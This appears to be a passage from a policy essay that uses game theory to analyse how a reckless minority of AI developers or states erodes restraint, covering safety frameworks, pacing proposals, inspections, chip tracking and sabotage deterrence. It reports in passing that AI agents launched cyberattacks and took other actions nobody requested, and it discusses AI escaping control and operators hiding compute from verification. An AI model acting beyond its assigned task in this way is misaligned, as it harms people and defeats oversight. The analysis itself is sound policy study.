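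A direct test could put people in races of five and have a computer play some of the companies, always choosing Unsafe. The number of computer players would range from zero to four, while the size of the race, the prize and the payoffs stayed the same. Participants would be told that some rivals might be computers, to avoid deceiving them. If people became slightly less careful with each reckless player added, a minority's influence would be roughly proportional to its size. The result would look more like unravelling if most people stopped being careful after the first reckless player was added.

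The experimenters could also tell some participants before the first round how many players are reckless, and let others find out as they play. Comparing the two groups' opening moves would help distinguish fear of what a rival might do from a reaction to what it has already done. In another version, one player's setback would wipe out everyone's earnings. This would test whether people still copy a reckless rival when doing so endangers the whole group.

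## Whether AI companies and states tie their restraint to the least careful rival

Nobody can run such an experiment on the AI industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both described in their safety frameworks how their own caution depends on their rivals. These documents list the abilities that would make a system dangerous and the safeguards the developer would then use. The models of spreading fear predict that companies will make at least part of their restraint conditional on others, and that one careless rival will be enough to release them from it.

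### Two clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels, High and Critical. The company doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while still in development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

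Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this exception. It applies only after a rival's release, so OpenAI couldn't invoke it merely because it feared one. OpenAI would also have to acknowledge the change, so outsiders should be able to tell if the company relies on the exception. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework as a whole, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies so little about the level of assurance. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, alongside the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act.

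The check on overall risk would be weaker than it seems if several companies had the same clause. In the earlier example of five developers, each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster until one became reckless and its chance rose to 5 percent. If one of the other four relaxes its safeguards, raising its own chance to 3 percent, the total chance of disaster goes from 8.7 to 10.6 percent. A company might honestly call that increase small, but if all four do the same, the total reaches 15.9 percent.

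A clause that ties a developer's restraint to its least careful rival is easier to defend when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever system helps most, so once a rival has released one without safeguards, a second may add little danger. With accidents, each system that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. An appendix, already present in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

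| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it would then do |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed until it can |
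| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that the company's models could replace its research staff or have doubled the pace of AI progress. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the safety nonprofit METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

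The first commitment resembles the lesson of Fudenberg and Koh's model for a leading firm, which can reduce the danger by slowing down only while it is ahead. The second makes Anthropic a conditional cooperator with a very strict condition, because it needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that it is careful, the chance that all four can is 41 percent. A single rival that is careless, or that is careful but can't prove it, is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

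Anthropic still plans to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It may argue that a model adds little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

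In the models of unravelling, fear stops spreading when it reaches players who hold back whatever others do. A minimum level of safety that companies keep unconditionally would have the same effect, since a careless rival could lead the others to lower their safety to that level but no further. The firmer the minimum, the better this works. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and its board can change the policy.

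### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

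Anthropic loosened parts of the policy twice before it dropped this promise, and it didn't mention rivals when it explained the changes in its change log. In October 2024, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason for further tests instead. Anthropic had come to believe that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require the stronger safeguards. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from many people having access to a model without safeguards, and that a trick to defeat the safeguards was more likely to give them that access than theft by an employee.

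Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, this time citing rivals as the reason. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. A moderate also ranks restraint against a careless rival as the worst outcome, but Anthropic argues that it would be bad for the world and not just for the company.

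Anthropic also admits in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen," but writes that it looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore dropped its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, not because a rival had already exploited it. This was a mild form of preemption, since Anthropic gave up a promise about the future but kept the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic's other statements fit this account. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective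 regulation.

The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Mowshowitz sums up the mood as "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Moderates with several rivals may need to be almost certain of one another, and a well-known moderate that withdraws a promise reduces that confidence even if its reasons are good.

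### A response, an excuse or a new estimate

A company that retreats from a safeguard may be responding to a reckless rival, or to the fear of one. It may instead have wanted to drop the safeguard anyway and used the rival as an excuse, or it may now think the danger is smaller. The theory of spreading fear applies only to the first case. The three cases can look the same on the day of the announcement, but what happens before and after should differ.

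| Evidence | Response to a rival | Excuse | New estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the retreat | After a rival cuts safety, or when that looks likely | When the safeguard becomes expensive | After new tests or analysis |
| The rival becomes careful | The company restores the safeguard | It finds another reason | It leaves the safeguard off |
| The company gains a long lead | It restores the safeguard | It leaves the safeguard off | It leaves the safeguard off |
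| A law would bind everyone | It supports the law | It resists or weakens the law | It thinks the law unnecessary |

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that wants an excuse will also wait for a rival to provide one. Suppose an observer considers the three explanations equally likely. The observer expects a company to drop a safeguard soon after a rival's careless release 80 percent of the time if it is responding to rivals, 60 percent if it wants an excuse and 20 percent if it has a new estimate. When a company does this, the probability that it is responding to rivals rises from about 33 percent to 50 percent, but the probability that it wants an excuse also rises, to 37.5 percent.

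The observer can learn more from what happens later. If the rival becomes more careful, the observer would expect the company to still leave the safeguard off with probabilities of 20, 80 and 90 percent under the three explanations. If the company does leave it off, the chance that the rival was only an excuse is now about 59 percent, and the chance that the company was responding to the rival drops to about 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but observers of the real companies have mostly had to judge from the first kind of evidence.

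Anthropic says it made its 2024 and 2025 changes because of new estimates, and its 2026 change because of what it expected rivals to do. A sceptic could fairly reply that a company has an interest in finding that a burdensome safeguard was unnecessary. Knowing whether the analysis existed before the safeguard became inconvenient would help to assess that objection. The 2026 explanation is even harder to check, because a company can say at almost any time that a reckless rival seems likely.

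The appendix on competitors makes it possible to check Anthropic's explanation later, because Anthropic says there that it will delay as needed if it has a clear lead or if its competitors turn out to be careful. If either condition holds and the company doesn't delay when its safety falls short, that would be strong evidence against its explanation. People outside the executive team might notice, since Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and, in some circumstances, with external reviewers.

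### Calls to slow down together

A company that sincerely fears its rivals should want a rule that binds all of them, and many people at the leading companies have asked for one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

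The signatories describe the assurance problem almost exactly when they write that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao of OpenAI adds in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories ask for the means to slow down, but they don't say whether anyone would have to use them or what should happen to a developer that refuses to join.

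Even so, the letter could make restraint easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. People can judge how many others are moderates more reliably from a public list of names than from rumour. But most signatories don't decide how fast their employers develop AI, and signing is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

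Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. Amodei argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The essay also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access of the kind employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
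2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as this is possible.

Amodei wants governments to require other leading companies to take the first step, so a reluctant domestic rival wouldn't have a choice. With a reluctant foreign rival, the only option is negotiation, which Amodei combines with continued export controls in the later essay.

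Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to a call to slow frontier AI development, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* also reports support from major developers, but mixed reactions from policymakers. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) adds the head of Google DeepMind to the supporters and notes that all of these companies were still building what they said they feared.

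In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases. Such a law would deal with unwilling companies within the United States. OpenAI's leaders said on the same day that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Yet Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

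### Sacks's two objections

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, responded to these calls by asking why companies need the government's permission to slow down. The White House science adviser similarly said that companies that believe their products are dangerous are free to stop.

This would be a good answer to a dove, but not to a moderate, who would rather race than be the only one to stop. Such a company can sincerely believe its own warning and still keep building. Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

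But the objection has some force if each additional system adds much to the danger. In the earlier example, where two sides each had a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster, a careful side did better by staying out when either system could cause one. A company that believes its own models add much to the danger has a reason to stop whatever its rivals do. So the companies' position is consistent only if they think that joining the race adds fairly little risk, or that their presence makes the race safer. Amodei takes the second view, arguing that a careful leader starts a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead on safety in this way also pushes its rivals to race to superintelligence.

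The second charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Sacks made this charge against the November plan, and *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) describes an earlier version of it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the companies may want to secure their position and block new competitors. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

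A moderate company wants a rule because it stops others from overtaking it, so the fact that a company would gain from a rule doesn't settle whether its proposal is regulatory capture. The details are better evidence. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company more in proportion to its sales, which favours established ones. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly restricts the companies at the frontier and gives those behind time to catch up. Anthropic's policy also asks regulators to try to spare smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. If a company insisted on the audits but quietly gave up the waiting period, its plan would look much more like capture.

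### Holding back alone

A company gives up more by slowing down without a law than by asking for one, so slowing down is stronger evidence of sincerity. Anthropic recently postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that the company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. During the training delay, staff moved to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems.

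OpenAI has held back too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in September that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while it and others were investigating thousands of cases of agents doing things nobody had asked for. A company whose own agents have just misbehaved has a reason to stop regardless of its rivals. So this pause shows that competition doesn't rule out stopping, but gives little evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a reckless competitor.

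Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors, but Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a wait of 14 days. The difference may be the clearest measure of how much rivals influence Anthropic. If both figures are meant sincerely, around four fifths of the restraint Amodei thinks appropriate depends on everyone else being bound by it. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure to keep pace and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first step, and says the wait may grow, so the gap could also reflect caution about an untested rule.

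Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks in total, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because a company can keep using its older models for research while it waits.

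These cases are evidence against the bleakest models, in which the mere possibility of a reckless rival makes every moderate give up restraint at once, but not against the milder ones. Anthropic held back for weeks rather than years, while it was by most accounts ahead, and that is when and for how long a moderate with something to lose would be expected to hold back. A developer that held back for a year while a careless rival overtook it would be much stronger evidence that one developer can sustain restraint alone.

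### The United States and China

No law can bind both governments as it could bind two American companies, so it matters more what type of rival each one faces. Katzke and Futerman think that each would prefer mutual restraint. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over other states. Katzke and Futerman reply that if this is true, a rival might go to war to prevent it, and a system that powerful might also escape its makers' control. The assumption that makes winning attractive therefore also makes the race too dangerous to want, and the remaining problem is whether each government can trust the other to hold back.

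The argument depends on governments sharing this view of the danger. In the earlier example of two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence, building alone was better than mutual restraint if the risk of disaster was below 10 percent. Two governments with the same values would therefore be different types if one put the risk at 20 percent and preferred mutual restraint, while the other put it at 5 percent and preferred to build alone. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fears were "becoming a panic". An adviser who believes that has less reason to see the race as a trust dilemma.

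The opposing view is that one side wants to dominate, and some people in each country suspect the other of this. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that Trump warned that stricter safety rules could give China an edge. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the Chinese side called the proposal to slow down a "Cold War tactic".

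Either a moderate government or one seeking dominance could have made any of these statements. A moderate American government that feared coming second would warn about China's lead, and so would one that wanted to win. A moderate Chinese government would distrust a proposal to slow down made by the country in front, and one seeking dominance would denounce it regardless. The two governments' actions are slightly more encouraging. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, around the time of a state visit in September. But a government gives up little by setting up a hotline, and even one that meant to race would want to hear about a rival's accident.

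A government's type may also depend on the terms it is offered. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. In the shared table, a moderate values mutual restraint at 4 and a successful strike at 3. If restraint means staying behind for good, the weaker side might value it at only 2.5 and so prefer to strike, like a dominator, even though it would keep the peace on equal terms. If China refused such an offer, an American official might conclude that China wanted to dominate, when the refusal showed only that the terms were bad.

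A country that seeks a large lead purely for protection looks to its rival very much like one that seeks the lead for its own sake. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. It is unclear what abilities the lead would involve, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances count too. The size of the danger affects whether to race, even if nobody learns anything new about China's intentions. The less a moderate would lose by being caught off guard, the higher the probability it can accept that its rival is a dominator and still hold back. An American government that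 thought second place was survivable could hold back despite serious doubts about China. If it thought second place meant subjection, it would race even if it believed China was probably moderate.

Mowshowitz argues that America has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This is an argument for slowing down before the two countries are level, since restraint is hardest in a close race in most of the models. The argument would weaken as China caught up.

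## Ways to limit the influence of a reckless minority

In Baliga and Sjöström's model of the fear spiral, players strike for three reasons: they can't see each other's costs, being caught off guard brings a loss (d), and striking first brings a gain (μ). A measure can weaken any of these three causes, or it can reduce the number of players able to strike.

Having fewer reckless players can do surprisingly little to prevent strikes. In the earlier population with costs of up to 0.95, 10.5 percent of players were dominators, none were doves, and everybody struck. Halving the gain from striking first halves the share of dominators, but everybody still strikes. A one-fifth cut in the loss from being caught off guard leaves the share of dominators unchanged but turns the calmest moderates into doves, and the share of players who strike falls to 40 percent.

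### Talk that separates the types

Moderates could tell each other that they want peace, but dominators have a reason to make the same promise. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can work anyway. In their model, two players each say "Hawk" or "Dove" at no cost, and then both decide whether to strike. There are no doves in this population, and the players fall into three groups:

- Very tough players have the lowest costs of striking and include all the dominators. They say Dove, and strike.
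- Fairly tough players are moderates with slightly higher costs. They say Hawk.
- Peaceable players are the remaining moderates. They say Dove and mean it.

If both say Hawk, both hold back. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both strike. If both say Dove, peaceable players hold back and very tough ones strike.

Two players who both say Hawk keep the peace because only moderates say it. A dominator never does, because it would lose the chance to surprise a trusting rival. A fairly tough player who says Hawk has to fight everyone who says Dove, but it always knows what its rival will do. Fighting is worse for peaceable players, so they prefer to say Dove and risk a surprise.

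Once both players have said Dove, each knows that the other isn't fairly tough. This blocks the contagion, because the fear of dominators would have spread to calmer moderates through fairly tough players.

Suppose that d is 1, all costs from 0 to 0.5 are equally common, and 1 percent of players are dominators. Without talk, everybody strikes. With talk, a player who says Dove and hears Dove back faces an 8.1 percent chance that the rival is very tough. Even the most nervous peaceable player can accept a chance of up to 8.8 percent, so all the peaceable players hold back. The table shows solutions to Baliga and Sjöström's equations for several shares of dominators, using the more peaceful solution where there are two.

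| Dominators | Very tough | Fairly tough | Peaceable | Chance that both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 94% | 88% |
| 1% | 7% | 11% | 81% | 68% |
| 3% | 8% | 24% | 68% | 51% |
| 4% | No solution | | | 0% |

Peace becomes nearly certain as dominators become very rare. As they become more common, a Dove message is less believable, so more moderates protect themselves by saying Hawk, and more pairs fight because their messages don't match. When dominators exceed about 3.7 percent, the equations have no solution and this kind of talk stops working. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might still help at that point, but they leave the question open.

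Even when talk works, it doesn't protect everyone. When 1 percent of players are dominators, a very tough player surprises a peaceable one in about 12 percent of pairs. Players may also ignore talk altogether. Then nobody has a reason to choose their words carefully, and everybody strikes as before.

If AI developers resemble these players, a company's statements in favor of cooperation reveal little, since a dominator would make them too. A company reveals more by saying something a dominator would avoid, such as publicly warning that it will race against anyone who hasn't issued the same warning. Rivals would have to understand this warning as an offer to cooperate, which is a lot to expect. AI companies' statements also reach investors and regulators, so they have consequences that the model leaves out.

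### How a third party inflames fear

Talk can also make conflict more likely, as when the hawkish extremist mentioned earlier provokes both sides through public messages. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the extremist is on player A's side and knows how reluctant A is to strike. Everyone knows that the extremist wants A to strike.

In the earlier population with costs of up to 1.5, 16.7 percent of players struck. Adding an extremist to the same population changes the result greatly. The extremist makes a provocative speech only if A is a moderate who could go either way, with a cost between 0.31 and 0.70. Player B hears the speech, expects A to strike, and strikes too unless it is a dove. A foresees this and strikes, as B expected.

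If A would strike anyway, or is too peaceful to be persuaded, a speech would only provoke B, so the extremist stays silent. But silence also raises B's chance of striking, from 16.7 to 23 percent, because B infers that A may be a hawk who needs no encouragement. Overall, A's chance of striking rises to 47 percent and B's to 35 percent.

Neither player can safely ignore the extremist, because each expects the other to react. Baliga and Sjöström don't know how much of the extremist's damage the two players could undo by talking to each other.

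### When inspections help

Inspections should work better than talk because they produce evidence that a dominator can't fake. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model of inspections, they can still backfire because secrecy can protect a small country from both a fearful major power and a greedy one.

Suppose a greedy power attacks a country when it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 30 percent, and a fearful power attacks when it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. If the chance is 40 percent and the country keeps secret whether it is armed, neither will attack. Compulsory inspections remove this protection, because the fearful power attacks if the inspectors find weapons and the greedy one attacks if they don't. If the country is equally likely to face either kind of power, it now has a 50 percent chance of being attacked whatever the inspectors find. An unarmed country would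 gladly let the inspectors in if it knew that the power was fearful.

The effect of AI inspections therefore depends on what the inspectors report. Revealing how capable a developer's systems are could frighten one rival and tempt another, while confirming only that the developer has kept a promise to pause is less likely to do either. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a similar problem. Inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that they threaten the security of the side being inspected. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, since a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work. That seems too hopeful now that companies use their commercial models to help build the next ones.

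Imperfect inspections can be enough to persuade a moderate to hold back. Suppose a moderate thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is racing in secret, and will hold back only if the chance is at most 10 percent. If inspectors would catch a secret project 80 percent of the time and never raise false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance to 4.8 percent, and the moderate holds back. If they would catch it only half the time, a clean report lowers the chance to 11 percent, which is still too high. In this example, inspectors need to catch at least 56 percent of secret projects.

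### What inspectors can check today

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of an AI agreement into three tasks: watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden data centres. It considers the first two feasible because inspectors can shut down a known site as a last resort and new chips come from very few factories. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need.

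Hidden chips are the weak point in tracking AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these were similar to H100s, they could fill about 45 data centres of 10 megawatts each. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, smaller hidden sites will become dangerous too.

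A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Meanwhile, the European Union's AI Act relies on developers to report how much computing power they use.

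Politics is also moving slowly. The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors it could do this, although its industry association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that on-site inspections are only one of several options in the bill, and that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise visits, which would give cheaters time to move the evidence.

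Governments have so far agreed to little that inspectors could check. In November, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but according to Udinmwen (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. Researchers from both countries have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and calls for more research and testing.

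### Agreements that bind once enough developers join

A moderate developer takes a risk if it holds back before it knows what its rivals will do. An agreement can remove this risk by taking effect only once a set number of developers have signed. Signing is then safe, as long as inspectors can tell whether the others comply.

The choice of number matters. Suppose each of five developers gets 4 points if all five hold back and 1 if all five race, as in the shared table. Each developer that races lowers the score of every developer that holds back by 1.5 points. A developer that races alone gets 3 points if it is a moderate and 5 if it is a dominator. Four of the developers are moderates, and the table shows how the result depends on the fifth.

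| The fifth developer | All five must sign | Four must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It signs, and all get 4 | It signs, and all get 4 |
| Dominator | It signs, and all get 4 | It stays out and gets 5, and the members get 2.5 |
| Always refuses | No agreement, and the moderates get 1 | It stays out, and the members get 2.5 |

If all five developers must sign, one refusal prevents the agreement. If only four must sign, the others can go ahead, and each gets 2.5 points instead of 1. No member wants to leave, because the agreement would then lapse and all five would race. A threshold of three would not help, since two outsiders would reduce each member's payoff by 3 points to 1, the same as without an agreement.

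If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of always refusing, requiring only four of them to agree instead of all five raises an agreement's chance of success from 59 percent to 92 percent.

With a lower threshold, the agreement can take effect without everyone's signature, so members have to tolerate an outsider that keeps racing. It also gives a dominator a reason to stay out. A dominator prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it signs if its refusal would start the race. If the others don't need its signature, it can refuse and take advantage of their restraint. Requiring everyone to sign therefore works better with dominators, while a lower threshold works better with developers that would refuse in any case.

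Conditional promises work only if the parties keep them. *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could change a state's priorities when it believes its survival is at stake, and relies on verification instead. In their survey of the causes of war, Baliga and Sjöström conclude that talk and costly signals may ease the Hobbesian trap, but that the parties generally need a binding treaty to avoid it.

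In September, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted Trump as saying that AI companies would be "policing each other". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, none of which is Chinese. The six have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors could give moderate developers evidence about their rivals, but only if the findings are shared among the companies.

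### Threatening to sabotage a reckless project

States can also try to stop a reckless rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could start with covert interference in training and escalate to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

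The threat of sabotage is meant to reduce the gain from moving first. In the shared table, a dominator gets 5 by striking and 4 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave it with 1, a chance of sabotage above 25 percent would deter it. If it expected 20 from winning instead of 5, the chance would have to be above 84 percent.

Critics at the research organisation RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack. Sabotage would then leave it with the same 4 points as restraint, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined rival would have to spend resources protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack.

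The more serious objection is that MAIM could start the preemptive conflict it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and neither knows exactly when to attack. If each of two states had a 1 percent chance per month of mistaking harmless work for a bid for dominance, and attacked when it did, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within three years would be 52 percent. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hurry, since it may finish before the attack.

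The comparison with nuclear deterrence doesn't remove this worry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the two cases. A nuclear state that waits is safe as long as it can retaliate, and the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. A state that waits while its rival completes AGI may be unable to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation.

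Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection by arguing that the danger comes from the race itself. States that fear subjection will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it, and poor information would then lead to early or mistaken attacks. MAIM is meant to make this less chaotic by having states agree on a ladder of responses, discuss which activities they won't tolerate, and allow some verification. The clearest candidate for a red line is a project in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a project would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond.

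This answer is convincing if governments already expect one decisive breakthrough. Mazarr doubts that they do, and reports that so far neither American nor Chinese officials seem to think this way. If Mazarr is right, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to control.

MAIM also depends on good intelligence about rivals' AI work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that states must be able to detect dangerous progress early enough to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Better security could also undermine MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage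 stopped working, only the threat of missile attacks would remain.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep their own programmes competitive, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to hurt. This lowers what a country loses if it holds back and the other doesn't. In the opening example, the same change reduced the share of players who strike to 40 percent. But the proposal conflicts with MAIM, under which states would avoid hardening their projects too much against sabotage, so governments can't fully adopt both.

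### Regulating or buying out a reckless developer

A government has simpler options against a company in its own territory. It can regulate the few developers able to do serious harm, as Amodei's plan would. In the network simulations, the best-connected players were also the most useful ones to make safe. New York's new law requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Rivals learn more about each other from these disclosures, but a small reckless developer can stay below the revenue limit. Enforcement is also uncertain. AI Policy Daily reports that Trump has approved a crackdown on suspected chip smuggling three times this year, but the US commerce secretary has not carried it out.

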